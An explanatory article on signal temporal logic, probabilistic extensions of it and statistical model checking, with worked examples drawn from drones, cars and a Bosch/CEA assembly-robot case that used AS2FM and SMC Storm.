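# Probabilistic signal temporal logic and statistical model checking for autonomous vehicles and robots

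## From a written requirement to a probability

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed or the distance between a robot arm and a person. Statistical model checking (SMC) estimates the probability that a system with random behaviour meets such a requirement. A computer simulates the system many times, checks each simulation against the requirement, and infers the probability from the share that passed. With STL and SMC together, engineers can take a requirement like "keep at least five metres from the car ahead for the next ten seconds" and estimate how likely the system is to meet it, with a stated margin of error. They use this combination for cars, drones and robots whose software and surroundings are too complicated for a complete proof.

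The basic object throughout is the run: one complete execution of the system, recorded as signals over time.

### Where the randomness comes from, and why proofs run out

Chance enters a model of a vehicle or robot in several places. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2013) lists unreliable sensor readings, uncertain effects of actuators (the motors and brakes that carry out commands), timing errors and unreliable communication links. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) calls stochastic modelling essential in robotics because robots share their space with people and unknown obstacles. Starting conditions, such as the gaps and speeds at the beginning of a lane change, also vary.

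Some events that a simulation treats as random have causes that the engineer cannot model. For example, the driver in the next lane brakes for a reason, but the engineer puts a probability distribution over the braking instead. The engineer does the same for the weather, the starting positions and the sensor noise. The joint distribution over all of these is called the scenario distribution, and the simulation samples from it.

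Classical model checking has the more ambitious goal of proving that a system meets a requirement or finding a counterexample. A model checker is a program that does this by exploring every state the system can reach. This works well for digital hardware and software but poorly for machines that move, because their positions and speeds are real numbers, which gives them infinitely many states. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, note that the problem is undecidable in most cases for continuous systems and for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Undecidable means that no algorithm can answer the problem correctly for every system.

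Numerical methods for computing probabilities exactly work through the states and transitions of a finite model, so the model's size limits their use. Zuliani and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10⁷ to 10⁸ states, which real control systems easily exceed. However, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol on models with more than 10¹⁰ states. This was feasible because the protocol's structure is quite regular, but motorway traffic has much less regularity to exploit.

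Some methods can prove properties of a trained neural network, but *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that often the network's architecture, the system model and the complexity of the states and disturbances determine whether they can be used. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) presents such a method for controllers that steer by camera. The proof needs the underlying state and a model of the dynamics, even though the controller uses only images. Because the method reasons about the worst case, it can be overly pessimistic about a system that almost always behaves well.

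One can nearly always still run the system. The physics engine, the traffic model and the neural network are treated together as a black box, and one feeds in disturbances and observes the output. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* says this approach scales better to complex autonomous systems. But a finite number of runs never covers every case, so the answer has to be statistical.

### Signal temporal logic

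STL came out of circuit design, where Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced it in 2004. Their paper *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* recounts that designers of chips with both analog and digital parts were checking simulated waveforms largely with hand-written scripts. A formal language made it possible to write one general monitor instead. The paper's running example requires the absolute value of a signal to stay below 6 at all times. Whenever a trigger rises, the absolute value must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. Many robot requirements likewise combine a standing limit with a deadline for recovery.

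The smallest formula is a predicate, which compares some function μ of the current signal values with zero. For the five-metre rule, μ is the gap minus 5. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the usual grammar, in which every predicate is a formula, and if φ and ψ are formulas, so are "not φ", "φ and ψ", and "φ until ψ" with a time interval attached. All other operators are shorthand: "eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means "not eventually not φ".

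Each construction has a yes/no meaning and a numerical one, the robustness, which measures by how much a run meets or breaks the formula.

| Formula | Holds at time t when | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| μ ≥ 0 | μ is at least 0 at t | the value of μ at t |
| not φ | φ fails at t | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | both hold at t | the smaller of the two values |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some moment between t+a and t+b, and φ holds from t up to that moment | for each such moment, the smallest of ψ's value there and φ's values up to it; then the largest of these results |
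| eventually[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment between t+a and t+b | the maximum of φ's values over that stretch |
| always[a,b] φ | φ holds at every moment between t+a and t+b | the minimum of φ's values over that stretch |

(Details vary between authors. In Maler and Ničković's version of "until", for instance, φ need not hold at t itself.)

Time bounds count from the moment of evaluation, so formulas can be nested. "Always within 10 seconds, if the gap is under 8 metres then eventually within 2 seconds it is at least 8" starts a new two-second window at every moment of the first ten seconds, so a monitor needs 12 seconds of the run to decide it. *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) defines this required duration recursively as the "horizon length". It is zero for a predicate, and "not" leaves it unchanged. For "and" it is the larger of the two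 parts' horizon lengths, and for "until" it is that larger length plus the operator's upper time bound.

Fainekos and Pappas motivate the numerical reading with two signals that can't be told apart by a yes/no verdict. Both satisfy "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units", but one does so comfortably, while the other only just does and fails when a little bounded noise is added.

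Suppose a car records the gap to the vehicle ahead once a second and gets 9, 7, 6, 5.5 and 8 metres. If the requirement is "always above 5", the margins are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 3. "Always" takes the minimum, so the robustness is 0.5 metres and the run passes. If the requirement were "always above 6", the margins would be 3, 1, 0, −0.5 and 2, the robustness would be −0.5 metres, and the run would fail. Now suppose the first requirement gains a second clause, that the gap be back above 7 at one of the last two readings. The margins for that clause are −1.5 and 1, and "eventually" takes the maximum, which is 1. "And" takes the smaller of 0.5 and 1, so the robustness of the whole requirement is still 0.5 metres.

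That 0.5 means the verdict would stand even if every reading were wrong by any amount less than half a metre. Fainekos and Pappas prove that, in general, the minimum-and-maximum value is never larger than the disturbance a signal can tolerate, though it may be smaller. They worked in metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL. For STL, Tumova and colleagues credit the idea to Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010).

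Robustness here is a minimum, so it reflects only the worst instant, and a run that dips to 5.5 metres once scores the same as one that stays at 5.5 throughout. The five readings also leave four seconds between them unobserved. Fainekos and Pappas handle this by bounding how much the signal can change between readings. Roughly, the verdict extends to the continuous signal if the gap cannot shrink between two readings by as much as the robustness, and if the readings are dense enough for the formula's time bounds. A robustness of exactly zero is ambiguous because negation flips the sign, so a formula and its negation can both have robustness 0 although only one of them holds. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) therefore treats zero as inconclusive, while *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* counts it as satisfied.

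### The satisfaction probability

For a given system, scenario distribution and formula φ, each draw from the distribution produces a run that either meets φ or does not. The variable X is 1 if the run meets φ and 0 otherwise. The satisfaction probability p is the probability that X equals 1, which is also the mean of X.

A probabilistic requirement then sets a threshold θ and demands p ≥ θ. Zuliani and colleagues give the example of an ignition that must succeed within one millisecond with probability at least 0.99. A single failed run refutes the claim that the ignition always succeeds in time, but it does not refute this one, since the truth of the requirement depends on how probable all the failing runs are together. (In this form the probability sits outside the formula. Some logics put it inside, with other consequences.)

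The value of p depends on both the system and the distribution of scenarios. Suppose a car keeps its distance with probability 0.999 on dry roads and 0.95 in rain. If one scenario in ten is rainy, p is 0.9941. If half are, p is 0.9745 for the same car. The value of p also depends on how long each run lasts. An hour contains 360 ten-second runs, so if p is 0.999 for each run and the runs are independent, the probability that the car keeps its distance in all of them is only about 0.70.

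### The loop

SMC estimates p, or tests it against a threshold, by repeating a short cycle:

1. Draw a scenario from the scenario distribution: starting positions, surrounding traffic, weather, noise.
2. Simulate the system until the run is long enough to decide φ.
3. Check the run against φ with a monitor.
4. Record 1 if the run meets φ and 0 if it does not.
5. Aggregate the recorded values, and either stop with an answer or return to step 1.

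*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes statistical model checking as, at its core, Monte Carlo simulation followed by a statistical evaluation. Zuliani and colleagues illustrate the aggregation step by replacing the simulator with a biased coin that comes up "satisfied" with probability 0.84. The estimate approaches the true probability as the tosses accumulate but is never guaranteed to match it exactly. The observed share was 0.860 after 1,000 tosses, 0.846 after 5,000, and 0.837 after 14,775, when their procedure stopped.

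The number of runs needed depends on the desired precision and confidence, not on the size of the system. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, compare this to opinion polls, where accuracy depends on the sample size regardless of the population size. The program also needs little memory, because it can discard each run after recording its result as 0 or 1.

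In *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004) compared their sampling tool with PRISM, a program that computes such probabilities numerically. The test was a standard puzzle in which philosophers around a table compete for shared forks. With 3 philosophers, PRISM was faster, taking 0.4 seconds while sampling took 35. With 25 philosophers, and about 10²⁴ states, PRISM took 2,470 seconds and sampling 531. With 30, PRISM ran out of memory, while the sampling tool handled up to 100 in under two and a half hours. The hardware is two decades old, but the pattern is general because the length of a single run grows far more slowly than the number of states.

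### What the loop takes for granted

Step 5 treats the runs as tosses of a single coin, which is valid only if they are independent and all come from the same distribution. The runs are not independent if the simulator carries state from one into the next. If an engineer retunes the controller halfway through the campaign, the runs come from two distributions, and the result is an average of two different values of p.

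Discarding runs is a less obvious source of error. Zuliani and colleagues warn that throwing out simulations whose internal clock advances too slowly may bias the result. Throwing out simulations that crash may also bias it if they crash more often in difficult scenarios, which seems likely.

The model must also assign a probability to everything that varies. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, give "a big warning" that the method fails for models that leave some choices without probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian in the model may step out or wait, with no probability given for either. Any simulation must still select one, so the estimate depends on the selection rule, which nobody intended as an assumption about pedestrians.

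In step 2, the requirement must be decidable on a finite piece of a run, because every run has to end. For formulas whose time bounds are all finite, Zuliani and colleagues prove, in a bounded temporal logic close to STL, that two runs which agree up to the formula's horizon get the same verdict, so the simulation can stop there. Maler and Ničković's circuit example, read over unlimited time, does not qualify because its outer "always" has no end. A finite run can reveal a violation but can never establish that the requirement holds forever. Statistical methods for unbounded requirements exist, but they need knowledge of the system beyond its observed runs. Daca and colleagues' method, for example, works on finite Markov chains, which are systems that jump between finitely many states with fixed probabilities, and it needs a lower bound on the smallest of those probabilities. For time-bounded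 requirements, observing runs is enough, which is one reason robot requirements so often have a deadline.

None of these conditions requires the simulation to be realistic. If the scenario distribution omits important scenarios, or the simulator uses the wrong tyre friction, the loop can still accurately estimate the probability in simulation, but that probability may not match the one in the real world.

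### Estimating p and testing a threshold

The recorded zeros and ones can be used to estimate p or to test whether p exceeds θ. The field has a founding paper for each problem.

*Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) presents a method for testing whether p meets the threshold θ. It is intended for systems whose dynamics numerical methods cannot handle, and it requires only sample runs. The user sets two error bounds, α for the probability of rejecting a true claim and β for the probability of accepting a false one. No test can keep both small when p lies exactly at the threshold, so the user also chooses an indifference region, from θ − δ to θ + δ, in which either answer is acceptable. With θ = 0.99 and δ = 0.005, the test has to be reliable only if p is at least 0.995 or at most 0.985. Simulation continues until the evidence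 favours one answer strongly enough, so the number of runs is unknown in advance, and it tends to grow as p approaches θ.

Hérault and colleagues took up the other question two years later, though two of them, Lassaigne and Peyronnet (2008), date their work on the idea to 2001, which makes the two lines of work about equally old. Their algorithm calculates how many runs are needed for a chosen precision and confidence, simulates that many, and returns the share that satisfied the formula. They contrast this with Younes and Simmons's procedure, whose sample size cannot be predicted.

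Neither hypothesis testing nor estimation is better in general. According to Zuliani and colleagues, testing is more efficient when the true probability is far from the threshold θ. For example, a few runs are enough to show that a controller that fails half the time misses a target of 0.99. But a test gives a yes or no for only one value of θ, while an estimate lets the reader apply a threshold later or compare two controllers.

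### What a confidence level promises

An estimate alone, say 970 successes in 1,000 runs, does not show how far it might be from p. The usual remedy is a confidence interval, a range computed from the runs by a procedure designed to produce ranges that contain p in a stated share of cases if the whole set of runs were repeated many times. For 970 successes in 1,000 runs, one standard procedure gives a range of roughly 0.957 to 0.980 at 95% confidence.

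A confidence level describes the procedure that produces the interval. If we repeated the whole exercise many times, with 1,000 fresh runs each time, the intervals would differ slightly and some would not contain p. Coverage is the long-run share of intervals that contain p, and a confidence level of 95% means that coverage is at least 95%.

In this framework p is a fixed number and the interval is random, so once the data are in, the interval from 0.957 to 0.980 either contains p or does not. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that p lies in that interval with probability 95%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" and traces it to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review,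 reports misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population studied, including people with long experience. A similar mistake appears in SMC's founding literature. Younes and Simmons define α as the probability of rejecting a claim given that it is true, but a page later they write the guarantee as the probability that the claim is true given that the test rejected it. These probabilities are different, and only the first follows from the design of the test.

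Bayesian methods can attach a probability to p itself, but they require a prior distribution, which expresses what one believes about p before the first run. They return an interval that contains p with a stated probability given that prior. Zuliani and colleagues work this way. They call this posterior probability "coverage", which can be confusing because other papers use the word for the share of repetitions in which the interval contains p.

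The 95% in a confidence interval is a long-run figure, not the share of runs that are safe or a measure of how faithful the simulation is. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that this figure holds only if all the assumptions behind the interval are correct. For SMC, those assumptions include independent runs and a fixed scenario distribution.

Even with all of them in place, a procedure's intervals may contain p less often than the stated confidence, because many popular interval formulas are approximations. Budde and colleagues therefore require a procedure to be sound, meaning that its coverage is at least the stated confidence for every possible value of p. Their definition also limits the interval's width, since the interval from 0 to 1 always contains p but is useless.

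The words "for every possible value" matter because many widely used methods reach the stated level only on average over all p. Suppose a 95% procedure has 99% coverage when p is below 0.8 and 80% coverage when p is above it. Its average coverage is 95.2%. But an engineer has one machine with one p, and if the machine is reliable, p is close to 1, where this procedure misses one time in five.

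## A drone and a car with uncertain sensors: what probabilistic signal temporal logic means

The software of a car turning right at a red light has only an estimate of an approaching car's speed, and it must decide during the run whether to go. Ordinary STL can't express that uncertainty because its predicates compare known numbers with zero. In 2015 two groups extended STL to cover such situations. Both called the result probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL), but they defined different logics. For the same requirement and numbers, one can return "false" and the other 0.96. In general, neither answer is the satisfaction probability p that statistical model checking estimates.

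### A threshold at every instant

*Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2016) puts the probability into the predicate. Let x be the state of the vehicle at time t, α a random quantity such as the speed of another car, and λ a function that is negative when the vehicle is safe. The predicate holds at time t when

P(λ(x, α) < 0) > 1 − ε

Engineers call this a chance constraint. The tolerance ε lies between 0 and 0.5. The distribution of α comes from the sensor data so far, so the constraint changes as new readings arrive. Once each predicate is true or false, "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" combine the truth values as in ordinary STL. If the distribution of α shrinks to a single value, the logic becomes ordinary STL.

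Sadigh and Kapoor note that a formula and its negation can both fail but can never both hold. "Not" flips the sign of λ, so "this point is not free" requires a probability above 1 − ε that the point is blocked. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sensor data give a 70% chance that the point is free. Then "free" fails because 0.7 is below 0.95, and "not free" fails because 0.3 is too. Letting both fail suits a controller, which can stay away from any point that is not clearly free. But an engineer who sees a requirement fail cannot conclude that its opposite holds. Sadigh and Kapoor's preprint, *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (2015), let ε go up to 1, so there a formula and its negation could also both hold.

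An "or" of probabilistic predicates can be too strict, because one predicate must reach the probability threshold on its own. For the turning car, Sadigh and Kapoor require that at every instant at least one of four predicates has probability at least 0.8: the car is far enough ahead of the other car, behind it, to its left, or to its right. Suppose the other car is equally likely to be well ahead or well behind. A collision is then impossible, but the formula fails because neither "ahead" nor "behind" reaches 0.8.

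"Always" can be too lenient because it applies the probability bound to each instant separately, not to the run as a whole. Suppose a requirement must hold with probability at least 0.99 at each of 10 instants, and at each instant it fails in exactly 1% of runs. The share of runs with no failures is 99% if the failures all fall in the same runs, 0.99¹⁰ or about 90.4% if the instants are independent, and 90% if no two failures share a run. The formula is satisfied in all three cases. A controller that works ten times a second has 100 instants in ten seconds, and the probability of a run with no failures can then be anything from 0 to 0.99. It is about 0.37 if the instants are independent.

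Where a system falls in that range depends on whether its errors persist from one reading to the next. A miscalibrated sensor is wrong in the same way at every reading, so its failures tend to cluster in the same runs, while independent noise at each reading spreads them over more runs.

### From a formula to a flight path

To plan with these formulas, Sadigh and Kapoor assume that λ is a weighted sum of the state's coordinates and that the weights are Gaussian. The sum is then Gaussian too, with a mean m and a standard deviation s that both depend on the state. The chance constraint becomes

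m + z·s < 0

where z depends only on ε. It is 1.645 for ε = 0.05 and 0.84 for ε = 0.2. The mean therefore has to be on the safe side by z standard deviations, which gives a safety margin that widens when the estimate is poor and narrows when it is good. (The intermediate steps of the published derivation omit a square root, but the final inequality is right.) Since ε is at most 0.5, z is never negative, and the permitted states form a convex set, in which the straight line between any two points stays inside the set. Optimisation software handles such sets efficiently.

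"And" and "always" only add more inequalities of this kind. "Or", "eventually" and "until" introduce choices, such as which side of an obstacle to pass or when to arrive. The optimiser represents these choices with two binary variables for each subformula at each time step. Setting one to 1 forces the subformula to hold, and setting the other to 1 forces its negation to hold. Two variables are needed because a subformula and its negation may both fail to hold. The result is a mixed-integer program, which is NP-hard to solve in general, so solving it can become very slow as formulas grow.

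The controller repeats the optimisation at every time step. It updates the distributions from the latest readings, approximates the vehicle's motion with linear equations, plans a fixed number of steps ahead and carries out only the first step.

Sadigh and Kapoor tried this in simulation. In one task, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had to take off, fly to a point one unit away along each horizontal axis and land there, without hitting a ceiling whose position it had to infer. It sensed a grid of points around its body, and a Bayesian classifier used the readings to estimate the probability that a given point was free. The tolerance was 0.05, and each plan covered 20 steps of 0.03 seconds. The first plan went straight through the ceiling. It satisfied the 95% constraint only because that probability came from the classifier, which began with a poor estimate of where the ceiling was.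 As readings came in, the estimate improved, the planned path changed, and the drone reached its goal safely.

A second quadrotor was allowed to climb above 0.1 metres only if its battery was above a minimum level with probability 0.8. It flew directly to its goal when the battery level was known perfectly, but stayed low when the level was very uncertain.

The car showed a similar change. When the controller treated the other car's speed as exactly known, it turned right before the other car had passed. When it treated the speed as Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.4 and used a tolerance of 0.2, it waited. The forecast uses the same uncertain speed for all 20 planned steps, so any error in it affects every step, and failures would probably cluster in the same runs.

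In all these tasks the behaviour became more cautious as uncertainty grew, as it should. But Sadigh and Kapoor show only one trajectory for each setting and do not repeat the tasks under random conditions, so there is no collision rate to compare with the tolerance. Each optimisation took less than 2 seconds on a 2.3 GHz processor, so it is unclear whether the method is fast enough to fly a drone that needs a new command every 0.03 seconds.

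*Active Perception and Control from PrSTL Specifications* (2021) keeps the tolerance between 0 and 0.5 but applies the predicates to a robot's belief, a probability distribution over the states the robot might be in. This suits tasks in which the robot has to move to see better.

### Using the thresholds to raise alarms

In Sadigh and Kapoor's logic, the vehicle's own state is a known signal, and the random quantity comes from outside it. Tiger and Heintz (2020), in *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, make the signal itself uncertain. In their logic, ProbSTL, a formula can compare a probability with a threshold, as in "always, Pr(altitude > 3) ≥ 0.99". It can also refer to predictions, such as the current estimate of the altitude two seconds from now. "Not" has its ordinary meaning, so the negation of "Pr(altitude > 3) ≥ 0.99" is true whenever the probability is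 below 0.99, and a formula and its negation never both fail.

They tested the idea on a simulated drone that had to stay above 3 metres while its altitude sensor's error varied, with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.4 metres. Over 300 seconds, at ten readings a second, they compared four alarms:

| No alarm as long as | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| the raw reading is above 3 m | 31.7% | 7.4% |
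| the filtered estimate is above 3 m | 13.3% | 6.5% |
| the filtered estimate is above 3.784 m | 0% | 65.6% |
| Pr(altitude > 3 m) is above 0.95 | 0.15% | 18.7% |

(The percentages are shares of the instants at which the drone was really too low, and of those at which it was not.)

The probability threshold missed almost nothing and raised far fewer false alarms than the fixed margin, because its margin shrinks whenever the sensor is accurate. But the test was unusually hard on the fixed margin. Under Tiger and Heintz's formula, the simulated altitude peaks at 3.7 metres, so the fixed margin would have set off alarms constantly even with a perfect sensor. They also set the fixed margin at 1.96 standard deviations of the worst sensor noise, while a 0.95 threshold corresponds to 1.645 standard deviations of the current estimate.

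In another of their simulations, the probabilities were wrong. A drone flew fast towards a restricted area and stopped 1.5 metres short of it. The prediction software assumed roughly constant velocity and had been tuned for slower flight, so the drone's actual positions fell far outside the region that should have contained them with 95% probability. The alarm on predicted positions went off although the drone never left its permitted area. To catch such errors, Tiger and Heintz use another formula that checks whether earlier predictions agree with where the drone turned out to be. It caught the problem in this flight and in one other.

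Thresholds on the probability at a single instant are still in use. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan, Kashima and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks an unknown drone near a no-fly zone while an attacker may be tampering with the position readings. For each instant, the monitor reports the highest probability that the drone is inside the zone or its safety margin, considering every falsification that is physically possible and statistically consistent with the readings. It then checks the sequence of probabilities against temporal formulas. A rise from below 0.05 to above 0.25 triggers the mildest warning, and a probability that stays above 0.65, or exceeds it twice, triggers the most severe.

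In simulated attacks, the monitor underestimated the true risk in 0.03% of assessments, compared with 28% for a standard filter that set aside suspicious readings. Yan and colleagues also ran the monitor on real flights of a small quadrotor. In this logic, a predicate and its reversal can both hold, because the worst cases for "inside" and "outside" may assume different falsifications. The guarantee covers the accuracy of the reported probabilities, but not whether the drone ever enters the zone during the flight.

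### Multiplying probabilities through the formula

The other logic of 2015 comes from Yoo and Belta, in *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, who wanted a drone to search for hidden, moving targets. For each target the drone's software keeps a belief about its position and updates it by Bayes' rule after every look through a noisy camera. The aim is to choose the path that is most likely to complete the mission, so a plan needs a score rather than a verdict of true or false. Yoo and Belta compute the score from the probabilities of the predicates:

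- for "not ψ", subtract the probability of ψ from 1
- for "ψ₁ and ψ₂", multiply the two probabilities
- for "always ψ", multiply the probabilities of ψ at all instants of the interval
- for "eventually ψ", multiply the probabilities that ψ fails at each instant, and subtract the result from 1

These rules are correct for independent events. But the parts of a formula often depend on the same instants, and then they are not independent, even if the instants are independent of each other. The simplest case is "μ and μ". If μ has probability 0.8, so does "μ and μ", but the rule gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

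Yoo and Belta's worked example has the same problem on a smaller scale. A target is visible at times 0 to 4 with probabilities 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and the requirement is "always in [0,1], eventually in [0,3], visible". The drone must therefore see the target at least once between times 0 and 3, and at least once between times 1 and 4. It misses the target throughout the first window with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.012, and throughout the second with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.024. Yoo and Belta multiply the probabilities of seeing the target in each window, 0.988 and 0.976, and get 0.964.

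But the windows share times 1, 2 and 3. If the five instants are independent, the probability of missing the target in at least one window is 0.012 + 0.024 minus the probability of missing it in both, which is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0048. This is 0.0312, so the exact probability of success is 0.9688.

Here the rule slightly underestimates the probability. With the operators swapped, to "eventually in [0,1], always in [0,3]", it overestimates the probability, giving 0.273 when the exact value is 0.193. Overestimating is the more dangerous error for a safety requirement.

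The multiplication rule's error grows as the time windows overlap more. Yoo and Belta's surveillance mission requires that, at every minute from 0 to 30, the drone will find each target within the next 40 minutes. This gives 31 windows of 41 instants each, and neighbouring windows share 40 instants. If the drone has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular target each minute, the multiplication rule gives a probability of 0.66 that it meets the requirement for that target. The exact probability is 0.95.

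Real sightings are not independent either, because a target behind a ridge one minute is probably still behind it the next. Yoo and Belta leave cases that violate their independence assumption to future work.

The score can rank candidate paths well even when its value is inaccurate, and it is quick to compute. In the simulations, the drone could go straight, left or right each minute. There were about 2.5 × 10³³ possible paths over the 70-minute surveillance mission, too many to compare, so the planner extended paths one step at a time and kept only the ten best. This does not guarantee the best path, but the planner chose each move in 2.94 seconds on average. Without the ten-path limit, the program was still running after five hours.

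In a search mission, the drone had to find a suspect called Tom within an hour and then a second suspect, Jerry. At minute 10, Tom was in view but the camera missed him. The drone updated its belief, kept searching, and found Tom at minute 29 and Jerry at minute 37. This is again one simulated mission, so it does not show how closely the computed scores match the success rate.

Yoo and Belta's language also has an operator that is true when the probability assigned to a formula reaches a given level. This probability comes from the multiplication rules, so it may differ from the satisfaction probability.

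One of its inventors later worked on a different approach. *Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis as Probabilistic Inference* (Lee, Yoo and Fitch, 2021) gives STL random predicates and then treats planning as statistical inference.

### The probability of a whole run

The remaining possibility is to leave STL as it is and put the probability around the entire formula:

P(the run satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − δ

This requirement sets a threshold of 1 − δ for the satisfaction probability p. Negation is not a problem, because the probability of "not φ" is always 1 minus the probability of φ. Overlapping windows are not a problem either, because the formula is checked on each run as a whole.

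However, the probabilities at single instants no longer determine the satisfaction probability. In Yoo and Belta's example, it is 0.969 if the five instants are independent. Suppose instead that visibility is fixed for the whole run, and that any visibility good enough for a hard sighting is good enough for all the easier ones. The highest probability of a sighting at any single instant is 0.8 in the earlier window and 0.7 in the later one, so the drone succeeds in both windows exactly when visibility is good enough for the 0.7 sighting. The same five probabilities then give a satisfaction probability of 0.7.

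| Where the probability goes | Result for the five-instant example |
|---|---|
| On each predicate at each instant, with ε = 0.05 | False, since no instant reaches 0.95 |
| Through the formula by multiplication | 0.964 |
| Around the whole formula | 0.969 with independent instants, 0.7 with one fixed visibility |

If a simulator models this dependence, for example by letting fog persist within each run, the share of successful runs reflects it. The whole-run probability is therefore the right one for a claim such as "the car keeps its distance for the entire trip with probability 0.99". It is less suited to live control because estimating it may take thousands of runs, while a chance constraint on one instant is a single inequality.

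Some planners therefore derive a whole-run guarantee from constraints on single instants. The standard tool is the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. For example, requiring a success probability of 0.999 at each of 10 instants guarantees at least 0.99 over all of them. But finer time steps require a stricter constraint at each instant. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that the method fails in continuous time, where there are uncountably many instants.

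Their alternative starts with a noise-free planned path and a feedback controller that steers the robot back towards it. They calculate a tube around the path that contains the robot's entire actual run with probability at least 1 − δ. They then tighten the requirement by the width of the tube, which shrinks the goal regions and enlarges the obstacles. If the noise-free path meets the tightened requirement, every run that stays inside the tube meets the original one. Because the probability applies to the tube as a whole, there is no need to add up probabilities over instants. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of tightening to verify a given system instead of planning for one.

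*Stochastic robustness interval for motion planning with signal temporal logic* also deals with random runs in continuous time, but uses a form of robustness. Its planner looks for a path whose robustness either meets a required minimum or is as high as possible, and its monitor can assess incomplete runs.

Ma and colleagues tested their 2026 planner on a real four-legged robot, which completed its task in all 50 trials. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for a guarantee as strong as their example of 99.99%. If the trials were independent, a robot that succeeds only 94% of the time would still complete all 50 about once in every 22 such tests.

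## An assembly robot that drops its block: estimating a probability to a chosen precision

After fifty trials of a real robot, the probability of failure could still be substantial, and more trials take time and hardware. Simulated runs need much less of both, so an engineer can first decide how precise an estimate should be and then calculate how many runs that takes.

In *AS2FM* (2025), Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues at Bosch and the French research organisation CEA applied this to an assembly robot whose software failed to notice a dropped block. Their tool, AS2FM, translates a robot's software into a model that a statistical model checker can simulate. They used the checker SMC Storm, which Lampacrescia, Klauck and Palmas built on the existing probabilistic model checker Storm and described in *Towards Verifying Robotic Systems Using Statistical Model Checking in STORM* (2024).

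### From robot software to a network of decision processes

The robot runs on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), a framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. A behaviour tree selects the robot's next skill. Its leaves check conditions or start actions, and its inner nodes determine the order in which the leaves run. At regular intervals, a signal called a tick passes down from the root, and each tree node that receives it returns "success", "failure" or "running".

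AS2FM reads the behaviour tree from the XML file that defines it. The engineer has to model the ROS 2 nodes, the leaves of the tree, and the environment by hand as state machines. The assembly robot needed 14 state machines, including the standard ones that AS2FM supplies.

The tool first replaces all ROS 2 communication with plain events. A one-way message becomes one event, a request with a reply becomes two, and a long-running task becomes separate events for its goal, progress and result. An extra state machine acts as a global clock and triggers the timers.

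Next, AS2FM turns every state machine into a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each step from one state to the next consists of a choice of action followed by a random outcome. If a transition of the original machine involved several operations, the MDP passes through an intermediate state for each of them. AS2FM also adds a two-state MDP for every type of event. Sending the event moves this MDP from "nothing waiting" to "event waiting", and receiving the event moves it back. Other parts of the system can act in between, as they can while a real message is in transit.

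The result is a network of MDPs in JANI, a file format that several model checkers can read. Most of the state machines are hand-written, so they can differ from the code on the robot. *Reference*, the SMC Storm documentation from CONVINCE, the EU project behind both tools, describes C++ plugins that can replace modelled actions. Such plugins might reduce these differences, but the assembly robot's model consists entirely of state machines.

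### A check that came too early

The requirement was that the robot either moves the block successfully or, if it has to abort the move, starts a recovery in time. Henkel and colleagues wrote it in linear temporal logic, a relative of STL without built-in time bounds, so the deadline appears as a comparison of clock values:

(abort ⇒ t_now < t_abort + t_timeout) until (success or recovery)

After a move is aborted, either the move must succeed or the recovery must start before the timeout expires. Otherwise, the run fails.

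The "until" has no time bound, so the simulator needs a limit on the length of runs. According to its manual, PRISM has a default limit of 10,000 steps and reports an error if a run reaches the limit before the property is decided. SMC Storm has a similar setting, and an example in its *A Statistical Model Checker implementation building on top of STORM* sets it to 400 steps.

SMC Storm estimated the probability of meeting the requirement at 0.499, with 95% confidence and a maximum error of 0.01. The simulated runs, which it can export as a table, showed the cause of the failures. The tree used an ordinary sequence node, which checked for a fallen block before the move but not during it, so if the block fell from the gripper during the move, the robot never started the recovery.

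Henkel and colleagues replaced this node with a "reactive sequence", which keeps checking for a fallen block during the move. They ran the checker again, and the estimate was 1.

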